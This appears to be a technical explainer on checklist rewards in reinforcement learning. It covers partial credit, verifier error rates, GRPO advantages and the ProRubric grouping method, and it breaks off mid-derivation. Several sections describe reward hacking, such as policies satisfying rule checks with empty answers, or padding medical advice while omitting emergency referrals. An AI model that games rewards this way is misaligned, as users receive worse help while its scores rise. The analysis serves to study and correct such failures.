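# Partial credit in checklist-based rewards: how it inflates scores, and when splitting a judgment into items helps or hurts training

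## How a checklist becomes a training reward

In each step of reinforcement learning, a language model receives a prompt and writes a response, and some procedure assigns the response a number called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, gives the model finished answers to imitate. Because reinforcement learning gives it only the reward, what the model learns depends heavily on what the reward measures.

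For years, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models, replaced the reward model with a program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise, even if the solution is long and fluent. It checks math by comparing the final answer with the known one, and code by running tests.

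Most requests come with no such program. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". There is no reference answer, because many different responses would satisfy the prompt. A program can count the bullets and search for the forbidden word, but a reader has to judge whether each bullet is about Paris. *VerIF* (2025), a paper on verification for instruction following, divides requirements into hard ones, which code can check, and soft ones, which a model has to judge. Sometimes the requirement itself is vague, such as the instruction to write "with a funny tone", an example from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). A response can also be partly right, for example if it gives three good bullets about Paris but uses the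 word "travel" in one of them.

Trainers can ask a language model to give such a response one overall verdict, yes or no. They can also split the request into a checklist of yes/no requirements, collect a verdict on each, and use the share of items that pass as the policy's reward. Averaging several verdicts can cancel some of the judge's errors, but it also gives partial credit to responses that leave part of the task undone. Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere analysed this trade-off formally, and we start with their terms and main experiment.

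### From prompt to number

The checklist comes first, before any training. A language model reads the prompt and writes the items. Dash and colleagues instruct it to produce questions that all have the answer yes if and only if the response is correct, to leave out anything that would merely be nice to have, and to put the most important question at the top. For the Paris prompt a good list has three items (K = 3, in the usual notation):

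1. Are there exactly three bullet points?
2. Is every bullet point about Paris?
3. Is the word "travel" absent?

The list then stays fixed for the whole of training, whether or not it came out as clean as this one. The policy writes a response, and a verifier, here another language model, judges it item by item. Each query contains the original instruction, the response and one question, and the verifier must output yes or no and nothing else. Writing vₖ = 1 for a yes on item k and vₖ = 0 for a no, the reward is the plain average:

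R = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Suppose the policy writes three bullets, on the Louvre, the Seine and the Métro, and the last one praises the Métro for cheap travel. The correct verdicts are yes, yes and no, so the reward is 2/3.

Two quantities describe how well a response actually meets the checklist, regardless of the verifier's verdicts. *Strict success* is 1 if the response satisfies every item and 0 otherwise, which is the product of the true item values. *Partial credit* is the average of those values. The Métro response has strict success 0 and partial credit 2/3. The reward is certain to equal partial credit only when every verdict is correct. If the verifier misses "travel", the reward rises to 1 even though the response fails the task.

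Verifiers err in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Imagine a verifier that applies item 3 to 100 responses, 80 of which really do avoid the word:

| True state of the item | Verdict yes | Verdict no | Share of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (80 responses) | 72 right approvals | 8 false rejections | sensitivity = 72/80 = 0.90 |
| Failed (20 responses) | 6 false approvals | 14 right rejections | specificity = 14/20 = 0.70 |

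*Sensitivity* is the share of truly satisfied cases that the verifier approves, and *specificity* is the share of truly failed cases that it rejects. The accuracy in this example is 86%. A verifier that always answered yes would still reach 80%, with sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, but its verdicts would give no information about the word. Dash and colleagues write p′ and q′ for the sensitivity and specificity of item verdicts, and p and q for those of an overall verdict, measured against strict success.

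### What the optimiser does with the number

Much of the work on checklist rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and measures each response against that estimate. GRPO drops the extra network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and lets the group's own mean serve as the expectation:

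Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, std is the standard deviation of the rewards within the group, and Aᵢ is the advantage. The next update makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change that probability.

Suppose that of eight responses to the Paris prompt, two satisfy all three items, four satisfy two, and two satisfy one. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the mean reward is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The responses that satisfy all three items get an advantage of +1.41, those that satisfy two get 0, and those that satisfy one get −1.41.

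The basic method in DeepSeekMath assigns the same advantage to every token of a response. The item verdicts identify which requirement failed, but training reduces them to one number applied to the whole text. A response that wrongly includes the word "travel" and a response with four bullets instead of three both score 2/3, and the update doesn't single out the word or the extra bullet. The policy can learn what went wrong only through comparisons across many samples.

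When every response in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. (With equal rewards, the formula would divide zero by zero; *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which applies the algorithm to prompts with several constraints, adds a small constant to the denominator.) Partial credit is useful in practice because it can avoid such ties. If none of the eight Paris responses is complete, an all-or-nothing reward gives all eight a zero and the computation is wasted, but an average still separates a response that scores 2/3 from one that scores 1/3.

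*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where rewards vary little. One proposed remedy is to drop the division, but the textbook notes that prompts on which nearly every response fails and a few succeed then count for less, and those may be valuable to learn from. Suppose seven of the eight Paris responses earn 1 and the last earns 2/3. The last response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if its reward were 0, because the size of the gap cancels out when a group has only two distinct rewards. A complete response also gets −2.65 if the verifier wrongly rejects one of its items and approves everything else in the group.

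### Where checklist rewards come from

Researchers used written criteria to train language models well before they used checklists. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI (2022), which applied one fixed set of principles to all prompts, and Rule Based Rewards (2024), which combined plain-language rules into a reward for safe behaviour. Two papers from July 2025 used a separate checklist for each prompt to train models.

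*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a response as acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is yes, but its scoring gives partial credit. For each item, the pipeline averages 25 grades from a judge model, each between 0 and 100, to reduce noise. If a small program can check the item, the pipeline combines the program's result with that average. It then weights the items by importance. The scores determine which of two responses is better, and the policy learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization, which uses only the ranking. Partial credit therefore affects how pairs are chosen and ordered, but it never enters the update as a reward. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks in the study.

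In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used the score directly as the reward in GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt, on questions in medicine and science. Each list has 7–20 weighted yes/no items. In one variant, the reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied items divided by the sum of all weights, which equals the average defined above when the weights are equal. They also observe that a program-checked reward is the special case of a list with one item. Partial credit can therefore differ from strict success only when a list has at least two items (K ≥ 2).

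### Training Command R7B on checklists

Dash and colleagues started from Command R7B, a small Cohere model with extra fine-tuning on mathematics and code. They trained it on 56,339 synthetic prompts from a public NVIDIA dataset. Each prompt includes one or more constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on another model trained on NVIDIA's instruction-following data, reports one to ten constraints per prompt and describes the dataset as noisy.

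DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote a checklist from the text of each prompt, mostly with five to eight items and occasionally with many more. In separate runs, two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B (about 20 and 120 billion parameters), acted as the verifier, with one pass per item. These runs did not use the constraint labels or the checking programs. GRPO ran for 500 steps with groups of eight. For comparison, Dash and colleagues also trained a policy on the exact rule checker, which removes errors by both the checklist writer and the verifier.

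The test was IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, all of which short programs can check. The training constraints belong to the same 25 types. The training data contains no mathematics, so MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, tests whether the policy lost other abilities.

| Reward in training | IFEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.89 | 87.60 |
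| Checklist, GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | 84.20 | 89.60 |
| Checklist, GPT-OSS-120B as verifier | 85.00 | 90.20 |
| Exact rule checker | 88.92 | 87.80 |

With model-written lists and imperfect verdicts, the two verifiers thus delivered 69% and 74% of the exact checker's improvement, which is a lot for a reward that never used the true labels. The 0.8-point difference between them is harder to interpret. It amounts to about four of the 541 prompts, if the score counts whole prompts, and Dash and colleagues report the best run from a sweep of learning rates for each setting. They also caution that they tested one base model at one size, in one domain.

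Dash and colleagues give one figure per run in the IFEval column and do not specify which of the benchmark's four scores it is. Zhou and colleagues define two scores that count prompts on which the response meets every constraint, and two that count individual constraints met. Each pair has a strict version and a loose version, which allows minor deviations such as an introductory line. In the terms used here, the prompt-level score is average strict success, and the constraint-level score is close to average partial credit. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89 on the strict prompt-level version and 83.57 on the strict constraint-level version. Dash and colleagues say that their evaluation uses pass/fail satisfaction of the instruction, which suggests a prompt-level score. Comparisons between their rows hold either way, but the 11-point gain may not be a gain in responses that meet every constraint.

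### What the rule checks measure

This set-up is useful because GPT-OSS-20B supplies the training reward while a separate deterministic program grades the policy. If GPT-OSS-20B did both, a policy that had only learned what GPT-OSS-20B tends to overlook would appear to have improved. The program also labels each constraint separately, so when researchers use the true constraints as the checklist, they can measure a verifier's sensitivity and specificity directly, item by item.

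The labels are very good but not perfect. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with a given sentence. A response that puts the sentence in bold follows the instruction, but a naive text match fails it because of the asterisks that mark bold type. The loose scores correct such errors but also pass some responses that don't follow the instruction.

A larger limitation is that IFEval's 25 instruction types include the number of bullet points and forbidden words, but not the topic. In the Paris prompt, three bullets about Rome that avoid the word "travel" would satisfy every rule IFEval could apply.

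This gap affects training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that models trained on rule checks tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. One of their 8-billion-parameter models rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. They also found that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Tülu 3 8B, for example, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on 58 unseen constraint types. Command R7B was trained and tested on the same 25 types, so its gain does not show whether it would improve on unfamiliar ones.

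Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of content more directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used language models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a response answers the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request when it could answer freely. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which fully passed the rule check but scored 2.00 for quality. Across five smaller model configurations, training on rule checkers' averaged verdicts raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 on a harder benchmark, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

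Dash and colleagues' run with the exact checker is the most exposed to this, because its reward ignores whether a response is about Paris or Rome. A checklist written from the full prompt can include the topic, as item 2 does, so training may have given the policies in the two middle rows more incentive to stay on topic. IFEval does not measure that difference, so the 88.92 is an upper reference only for rule compliance.

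## What an incomplete response earns, and what the model learns from it

When the verifier makes mistakes, the reward for an incomplete response, such as the one about the Métro, depends partly on chance. Dash and colleagues derive the average reward from the verifier's error rates and the share of items the response satisfies.

### The expected reward

Start with one item. The verifier approves it with probability p′ (the sensitivity) if the response satisfies it, and with probability 1 − q′ (one minus the specificity) if the response fails it. With Y = 1 for a satisfied item and Y = 0 for a failed one, a single formula covers both cases:

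P(yes) = (1 − q′) + α′Y, where α′ = p′ + q′ − 1

The quantity α′ is the *informativeness* of the item verdicts. It measures how much more likely an approval becomes when the response really does satisfy the item. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that approves satisfied and failed items equally often. The reward is the average of K such verdicts, so:

Expected reward = (1 − q′) + α′ × (share of items satisfied)

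This assumes that p′ and q′ are the same for every item and every response. The verifier's errors on different items need not be independent, because dependence changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

A complete response satisfies every item, so it earns p′ on average. An incomplete response is worth 0 under strict success, so everything it earns is inflation. Its share of satisfied items is also its *relaxation gap* Δ*, the amount by which that share exceeds strict success. This gives:

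Inflation of an incomplete response = (1 − q′) + α′Δ*

The term 1 − q′ is the average reward that a response would get from false approvals if it satisfied none of the items. The term α′Δ* is partial credit, the extra reward for the items that the response satisfies.

Dash and colleagues measured these rates on responses that Command R7B wrote before training. GPT-OSS-20B had an item-level sensitivity of 0.873 and a specificity of 0.717, so α′ was 0.590. With these rates and an eight-item checklist, a near miss (a response that fails exactly one item) would earn 0.283 + 0.590 × 0.875, or about 0.80, and a complete response would earn 0.87. The difference is 0.07, compared with 1 under strict success.

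A perfect verifier would give the near miss 0.875, which is more than GPT-OSS-20B gives it, because GPT-OSS-20B also rejects some items that the response satisfies. It would widen the gap between the near miss and a complete response from 0.07 to 0.125, but it could not remove the inflation, because the formula still leaves Δ* when q′ = 1 and α′ = 1.

A policy can therefore earn a high average reward even when many of its responses are incomplete. If it satisfies each of eight items with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a perfect verifier gives it a mean reward of 0.90, but only 43% of its responses satisfy all eight.

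### Offsets that cancel in GRPO

GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so inflation affects training only if it changes how responses to the same prompt compare. The advantages stay the same if a verifier adds 0.2 to every reward in the group, because the mean also rises by 0.2, or if it halves every reward, because the standard deviation also halves. In general, replacing each reward r with a·r + b, for any positive a, doesn't change the advantages, except for a tiny effect from the constant that some implementations add to the denominator.

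A trainer who knows the verifier's error rates might try to correct each reward by subtracting the false-approval rate and dividing by the informativeness. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that GRPO's normalisation cancels this correction, so the run is the same as one on uncorrected rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) proves the same property for rewards that a model assigns to individual steps of a solution. In *SetGRPO* (2026), applying four such transformations to frozen groups of responses caused no systematic change in the coefficients that drive the update.

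The expected checklist reward has this form, with b = 1 − q′, a = α′ and r equal to the share of items satisfied. If the error rates are the same for every response in the group, false approvals therefore favour no response on average. Individual verdicts still vary by chance, and this noise more easily hides the difference between two responses when α′ is small. Partial credit does not cancel, because it differs from one response to the next. On a list of eight items, Δ* is 0 for a complete response, 7/8 for one that fails one item and 5/8 for one that fails three.

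False approvals do harm when they favour some responses in a group over others. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One checklist item requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier approves the item anyway.

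To find out how common such approvals are, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had passed during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a given item while keeping generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still approved 82.0% of the items it had approved before, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The test relies on GPT-5.5 to remove the content cleanly, but imperfect edits are unlikely to explain rates this high.

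A single error of this kind can reverse what the policy learns from a response. Suppose that two of four responses satisfy all eight items and the other two satisfy seven. With correct verdicts, both incomplete responses get an advantage of −1. If the verifier wrongly approves the missing item in one of them, that response's advantage rises to +0.58, the same as for the complete responses, and the other incomplete response's advantage drops to −1.73. Fan and Yoon report sign reversals like this in recorded training groups. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the training reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

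### Four responses to one prompt

Uneven false approvals are avoidable in principle, but partial credit changes the advantages even when every verdict is right. The table shows a group of four responses to a prompt with eight items. It lists what each response earns with GPT-OSS-20B's error rates, and the advantages that follow from accurate averaging and from strict success. The standard deviation divides by the number of responses, as in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026).

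| Items satisfied | Share satisfied | Expected reward with GPT-OSS-20B | Advantage, averaging | Advantage, strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1.000 | 0.873 | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.799 | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.799 | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.652 | −1.61 | −0.58 |

Averaging makes both near misses more likely, although neither completes the task. Together they receive 29% of the group's positive advantage. Strict success makes them less likely, but it gives them the same advantage as the response that fails three items, so the policy gets no information about which failures came close. The expected rewards in the third column produce the same advantages as accurate averaging because they differ from the true shares only by a common offset and scale.

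Whether a near miss gets a positive advantage depends on the other responses in its group. If they are all complete, its advantage is negative under both rules. When verdicts are accurate, averaging doesn't change which response is best, because a complete response always gets the highest reward. The policy might therefore learn to produce near misses first and complete responses later.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the model can get stuck instead. They analyse a simplified policy trained with exact gradients. Each possible output has its own score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The score grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the mean reward. One of their simulations gives the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the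 policy starts with a probability of 1% for the best output and 30% for the mediocre one, the mean reward is −0.44 and the two outputs have similar advantages, 1.44 and 1.24. But the mediocre output's score grows about 26 times as fast, because the policy produces that output 30 times as often.

The policy then concentrates on the mediocre output. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output is rare enough at the start, the policy can take arbitrarily long to reach it. Giving the mediocre output a low reward avoids this delay.

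Shang and colleagues then tested the idea with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. Every prompt in a dataset contained the same two constraints, which a program checked. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 if the response satisfied both and 0 otherwise. When the untrained policy satisfied one constraint noticeably more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two initial rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. However, the initial rates alone don't determine which reward is better, because in some cases with very unequal rates the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, including some where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Because a program checked the constraints, an AI judge's errors can't explain the differences.

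### When partial credit is the right target

The analysis so far counts partial credit as an error because its target is strict success. Dash and colleagues chose that target because their evaluation is pass/fail, and they regard partial credit as a relaxation that may make optimisation easier. For many tasks, though, an incomplete answer still has value. Someone who asks for eight relevant studies and receives seven has most of what they wanted. Fan and Yoon measure success by the weighted share of items that a response fully satisfies.

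If the target is the share of satisfied items, the relaxation gap is no longer an error. A near miss that satisfies seven of eight items should score 0.875, so the 0.80 it would get from GPT-OSS-20B is slightly too low. The two near misses in the table also correctly receive positive advantages, because both are better than the group's average.

The choice of target depends on whether each item has value without the others. Seven studies are useful without the eighth. But if a patient needs to go to an emergency department, good advice about hydration doesn't make up for failing to say so. An average gives partial credit in both cases.

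### Compensation in medical advice

When the reward is an average or weighted sum of item scores, a policy can make up for a failed item by satisfying others. This is called compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that extra items can offset failures on essential ones this way, and its reward drops to zero when a response clearly fails an essential item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how compensation affects a trained policy, mainly in medical advice.

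The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts, each with a checklist of about 30 weighted items. Another language model, Doubao-mini, was the verifier, and the reward was the weighted sum of its verdicts. They then scored the policies in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. *Coverage* is the score on a checklist specific to each question, which resembles the training checklists. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physician-written items held out of training. These items measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

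After 300 steps, the smaller model's coverage had risen from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. The same thing happened in all three runs with different random seeds. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the loss came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for that case. One of those items requires an emergency referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

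The researchers trace this to what each item contributes to the reward. If the verdicts are accurate, each percentage-point increase in the policy's chance of satisfying an item raises the expected weighted sum in proportion to the item's weight, regardless of how hard the item is. In one training prompt, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the 32 items have a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, or 4.3% of the reward. Stating that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8, or 3.4%, although it requires no medical judgment and only repeats what the user said.

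This incentive can be measured before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming something that a checklist item mentions, without analysing it, added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unwarranted high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Both changes were smaller than the 1.1 points added by a paraphrase with the same meaning. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops the key recommendation but names one more item gains about six points.

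### Testing other explanations

Length could also explain the result, so the researchers halved the response limit. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. The researchers also tripled the weights of critical items, set those of duplicate and formatting items to zero, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was then 25.3.

A KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from its starting point, helped at its strongest setting. Appropriateness reached 49.3, compared with less than 28 at two weaker settings. But coverage at the strongest setting was only 28.4, and the answers were not much longer than the untrained model's, so the policy had changed little.

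The training data alone don't explain the loss either. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from the collection that supplied the medical prompts raised appropriateness to 66.3. Each response was the best of six by checklist score, so high-scoring answers can still be appropriate. In medicine, the fine-tuned model also matched the coverage of the model trained with the researchers' own method, described below, and was far more appropriate. But fine-tuning lowered the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, by 12.0 points.

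### Grouping items that must hold together

The researchers' method, ProRubric, divides the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the response complies with every item in it. With cᵢ = 1 when the response complies with item i and 0 otherwise, and W_g for the total weight of the items in group g, the reward is:

R = Σ_g W_g × (product of cᵢ over the items in group g) / Σ_g W_g

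For an item that describes something to avoid, compliance means that the response avoids it. The formula changes how much each item contributes. Let xᵢ be the probability that the policy complies with item i, and suppose that compliance with different items is independent. The marginal incentive, which is how fast the expected reward rises with xᵢ, is:

∂E[R]/∂xᵢ = (W_g / Σ W) × (product of xⱼ over the other items in the same group)

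For example, a checklist might have eight equally weighted items in two groups of four. In one group, the policy satisfies three easy items with probability 0.9 each and a hard one with probability 0.2. Under a plain average, each item's marginal incentive is 0.125. If the reward instead multiplies the item scores within each group and averages the two products, the incentive is 0.36 for the hard item and 0.08 for each easy one. The policy then gains most from improving on the item it usually misses. But if it usually misses several items in the same group, the incentive is close to zero for all of them, and the policy learns little from the reward.

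Grouping alone cannot penalise behaviour that no item mentions, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group: a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. For the car accident prompt, the 32 items became four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the response omits urgent medical evaluation or presents the situation as non-urgent. A language model writes these group descriptions once, before training. The verifier then gives one verdict per group. The training code therefore never multiplies separate item verdicts, and the product in the formula describes the rule the verifier should apply.

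In the edit test, naming an item no longer raised the reward when the researchers grouped the original items without rewriting them (−0.3 points). Under ProRubric, naming an item added 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, and adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward only slightly, by 0.8 points with the unchanged items and 2.2 with ProRubric. This may be partly because removing another required element from a group that has already failed doesn't lower the reward further.

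The table compares the smaller model's results after training. Each trained row is the average of three runs.

| Reward in medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strongest KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
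| Weighted sum, one item on appropriateness added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original items in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with graded credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, so the combination rule causes part of the loss. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points and also had higher coverage than the weighted sum. At the larger scale, it reached 45.8 against 29.5.

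The strict requirement that every item in a group must hold seems less important. Graded credit for each group worked about as well, and so did a single score from 1 to 10 for the whole unchanged list. None of these variants adds up separate verifier scores for each item. In the version with a single group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups contained only identical rewards and so gave no reward signal.

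ProRubric's appropriateness of 36.8 is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the checklist, so part of the difference is a trade-off against coverage. But the reward still adds up the groups, so a high score in one group can also make up for a low score in another. ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, more than three times the original length.

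### Missing items as a rival explanation

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that answers grew longer during checklist training and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. It attributes the problem that remains with stronger verifiers to checklists that reward the presence of content but don't penalize important kinds of failure. Better rules for combining item scores would not fix that on their own.

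*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a result that supports this explanation. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Even with the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping the original items. Adding the item to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count the item as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' items in the test. Still, the result suggests that the weighted sum is unlikely to be the only problem, and the two remedies appear to work better together.

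### An AI judge scored appropriateness

Physicians wrote the items for appropriateness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, decided whether the trained policies' answers met them. On other responses that physicians had already labeled, its agreement with those labels was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians.

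The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 19.3 according to GPT-5.6-luna and by 8.2 according to Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training verifier. All three judges scored ProRubric higher than the weighted sum, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's group descriptions, which could have favoured that method. In the one run where a different model wrote them, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

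The researchers also asked two judges to compare pairs of answers without a checklist. Excluding ties and inconsistent decisions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answer over the weighted-sum policy's in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The judges disagreed on ProRubric, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in only 33% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

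### Domains without the collapse

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare them, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply the same four questions in all three domains, such as whether the response deals with the main request first and whether it avoids repetition. The table shows how the average score changed from the untrained model and how much reward the weighted sum gave for naming an item in the edit test.

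| Domain | Change after weighted-sum training | Change after ProRubric training | Weighted-sum reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

Writing improved under the weighted sum, and both judges preferred the trained policy's texts in almost every decided pair. In dialogue, the score fell much less than in medicine, and both judges preferred the trained policy more often than the untrained one.

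Rewards for naming items only partly explain this pattern. Medicine has the highest such reward and the largest loss, but science lost 11.2 points with no reward for naming. The researchers attribute the loss in science to another incentive, since adding correct material that nobody requested raised the reward there by 10.8 points. But the same kind of addition raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, where the trained policy improved, and the researchers don't explain this difference. They also can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the checklist's form, because the science checklists average 7.5 items while those in the other domains average 27 to 32.

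On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage of the literature, the weighted sum worked slightly better than ProRubric. The smaller model's score rose from 51.8 to 62.9 with the weighted sum and to 61.1 with ProRubric. Models trained with ProRubric tended to summarise the main research methods and sometimes left out niche ones that the weighted-sum models listed.

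## When averaged item verdicts beat one overall verdict in theory

A trainer can avoid partial credit by asking the verifier for one overall verdict on each response. An incomplete response then gets 0 unless the verifier approves it by mistake. But a complete response loses its entire reward if that one verdict is wrong, whereas it loses only an eighth if one verdict on a list of eight items is wrong. Dash and colleagues proved a theorem that compares the two rewards, with separate conditions for complete and incomplete responses. Their verifiers easily meet the condition for complete responses but often fail to meet the one for incomplete responses.

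### Three versions of one update

The theorem concerns what a single sampled response contributes to the policy's update, which in its simplest form is (reward − b) × s. The vector s is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, so moving the parameters along s makes the response more likely. The baseline b is a number that depends only on the prompt, such as the reward the policy usually earns on it.

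Dash and colleagues compare three updates that differ only in the reward:

| Update | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | (S − b) × s | strict success: 1 if the response satisfies every item, otherwise 0 |
| Overall verdict | (V − b) × s | the verifier's single verdict: 1 for yes, 0 for no |
| Checklist | (R − b) × s | the average of K item verdicts |

The baseline is the same in all three updates, so subtracting the ideal update from the other two cancels it and leaves (V − S) × s and (R − S) × s. Both differences are multiples of the same vector s, so comparing the average of (V − S)² with the average of (R − S)², each taken over the verifier's chance errors, shows which update is closer to the ideal.

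Each of these averages is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The bias is the difference between the average reward and S, and the variance measures how much the reward scatters around its own average. Take a complete response, for which S = 1. The verifier approves it with probability p, the overall sensitivity, so the bias has size 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). The squared error is:

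(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The expected squared error of the overall verdict is the probability that the verdict is wrong, because (V − S)² is 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. For an incomplete response, this probability is 1 − q, where q is the overall specificity.

### The condition for complete responses

On a complete response, the verifier approves each item with probability p′, so the checklist reward has a bias of size 1 − p′. If the errors on different items are independent, averaging K verdicts divides their variance by K:

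Checklist error on a complete response = (1 − p′)² + p′(1 − p′)/K

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the same averaging argument for weighted lists, where the result depends on an effective number of items. This number equals the length of the list when all the weights are equal.

For K = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − p′, and a longer list can only lower it. The checklist error is therefore at most 1 − p′, which is no larger than 1 − p when p′ ≥ p. This inequality is the theorem's condition for complete responses, and it means that the verifier is at least as sensitive on single items as on whole responses.

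### The condition for incomplete responses

An incomplete response should earn 0, so its whole average reward is bias. That average is the inflation formula from the previous section, (1 − q′) + α′Δ*, here called A for short. The variance of a yes/no verdict is never more than 1/4, so the variance of K independent verdicts, averaged, is at most 1/(4K). The checklist error is therefore no larger than that of the overall verdict if:

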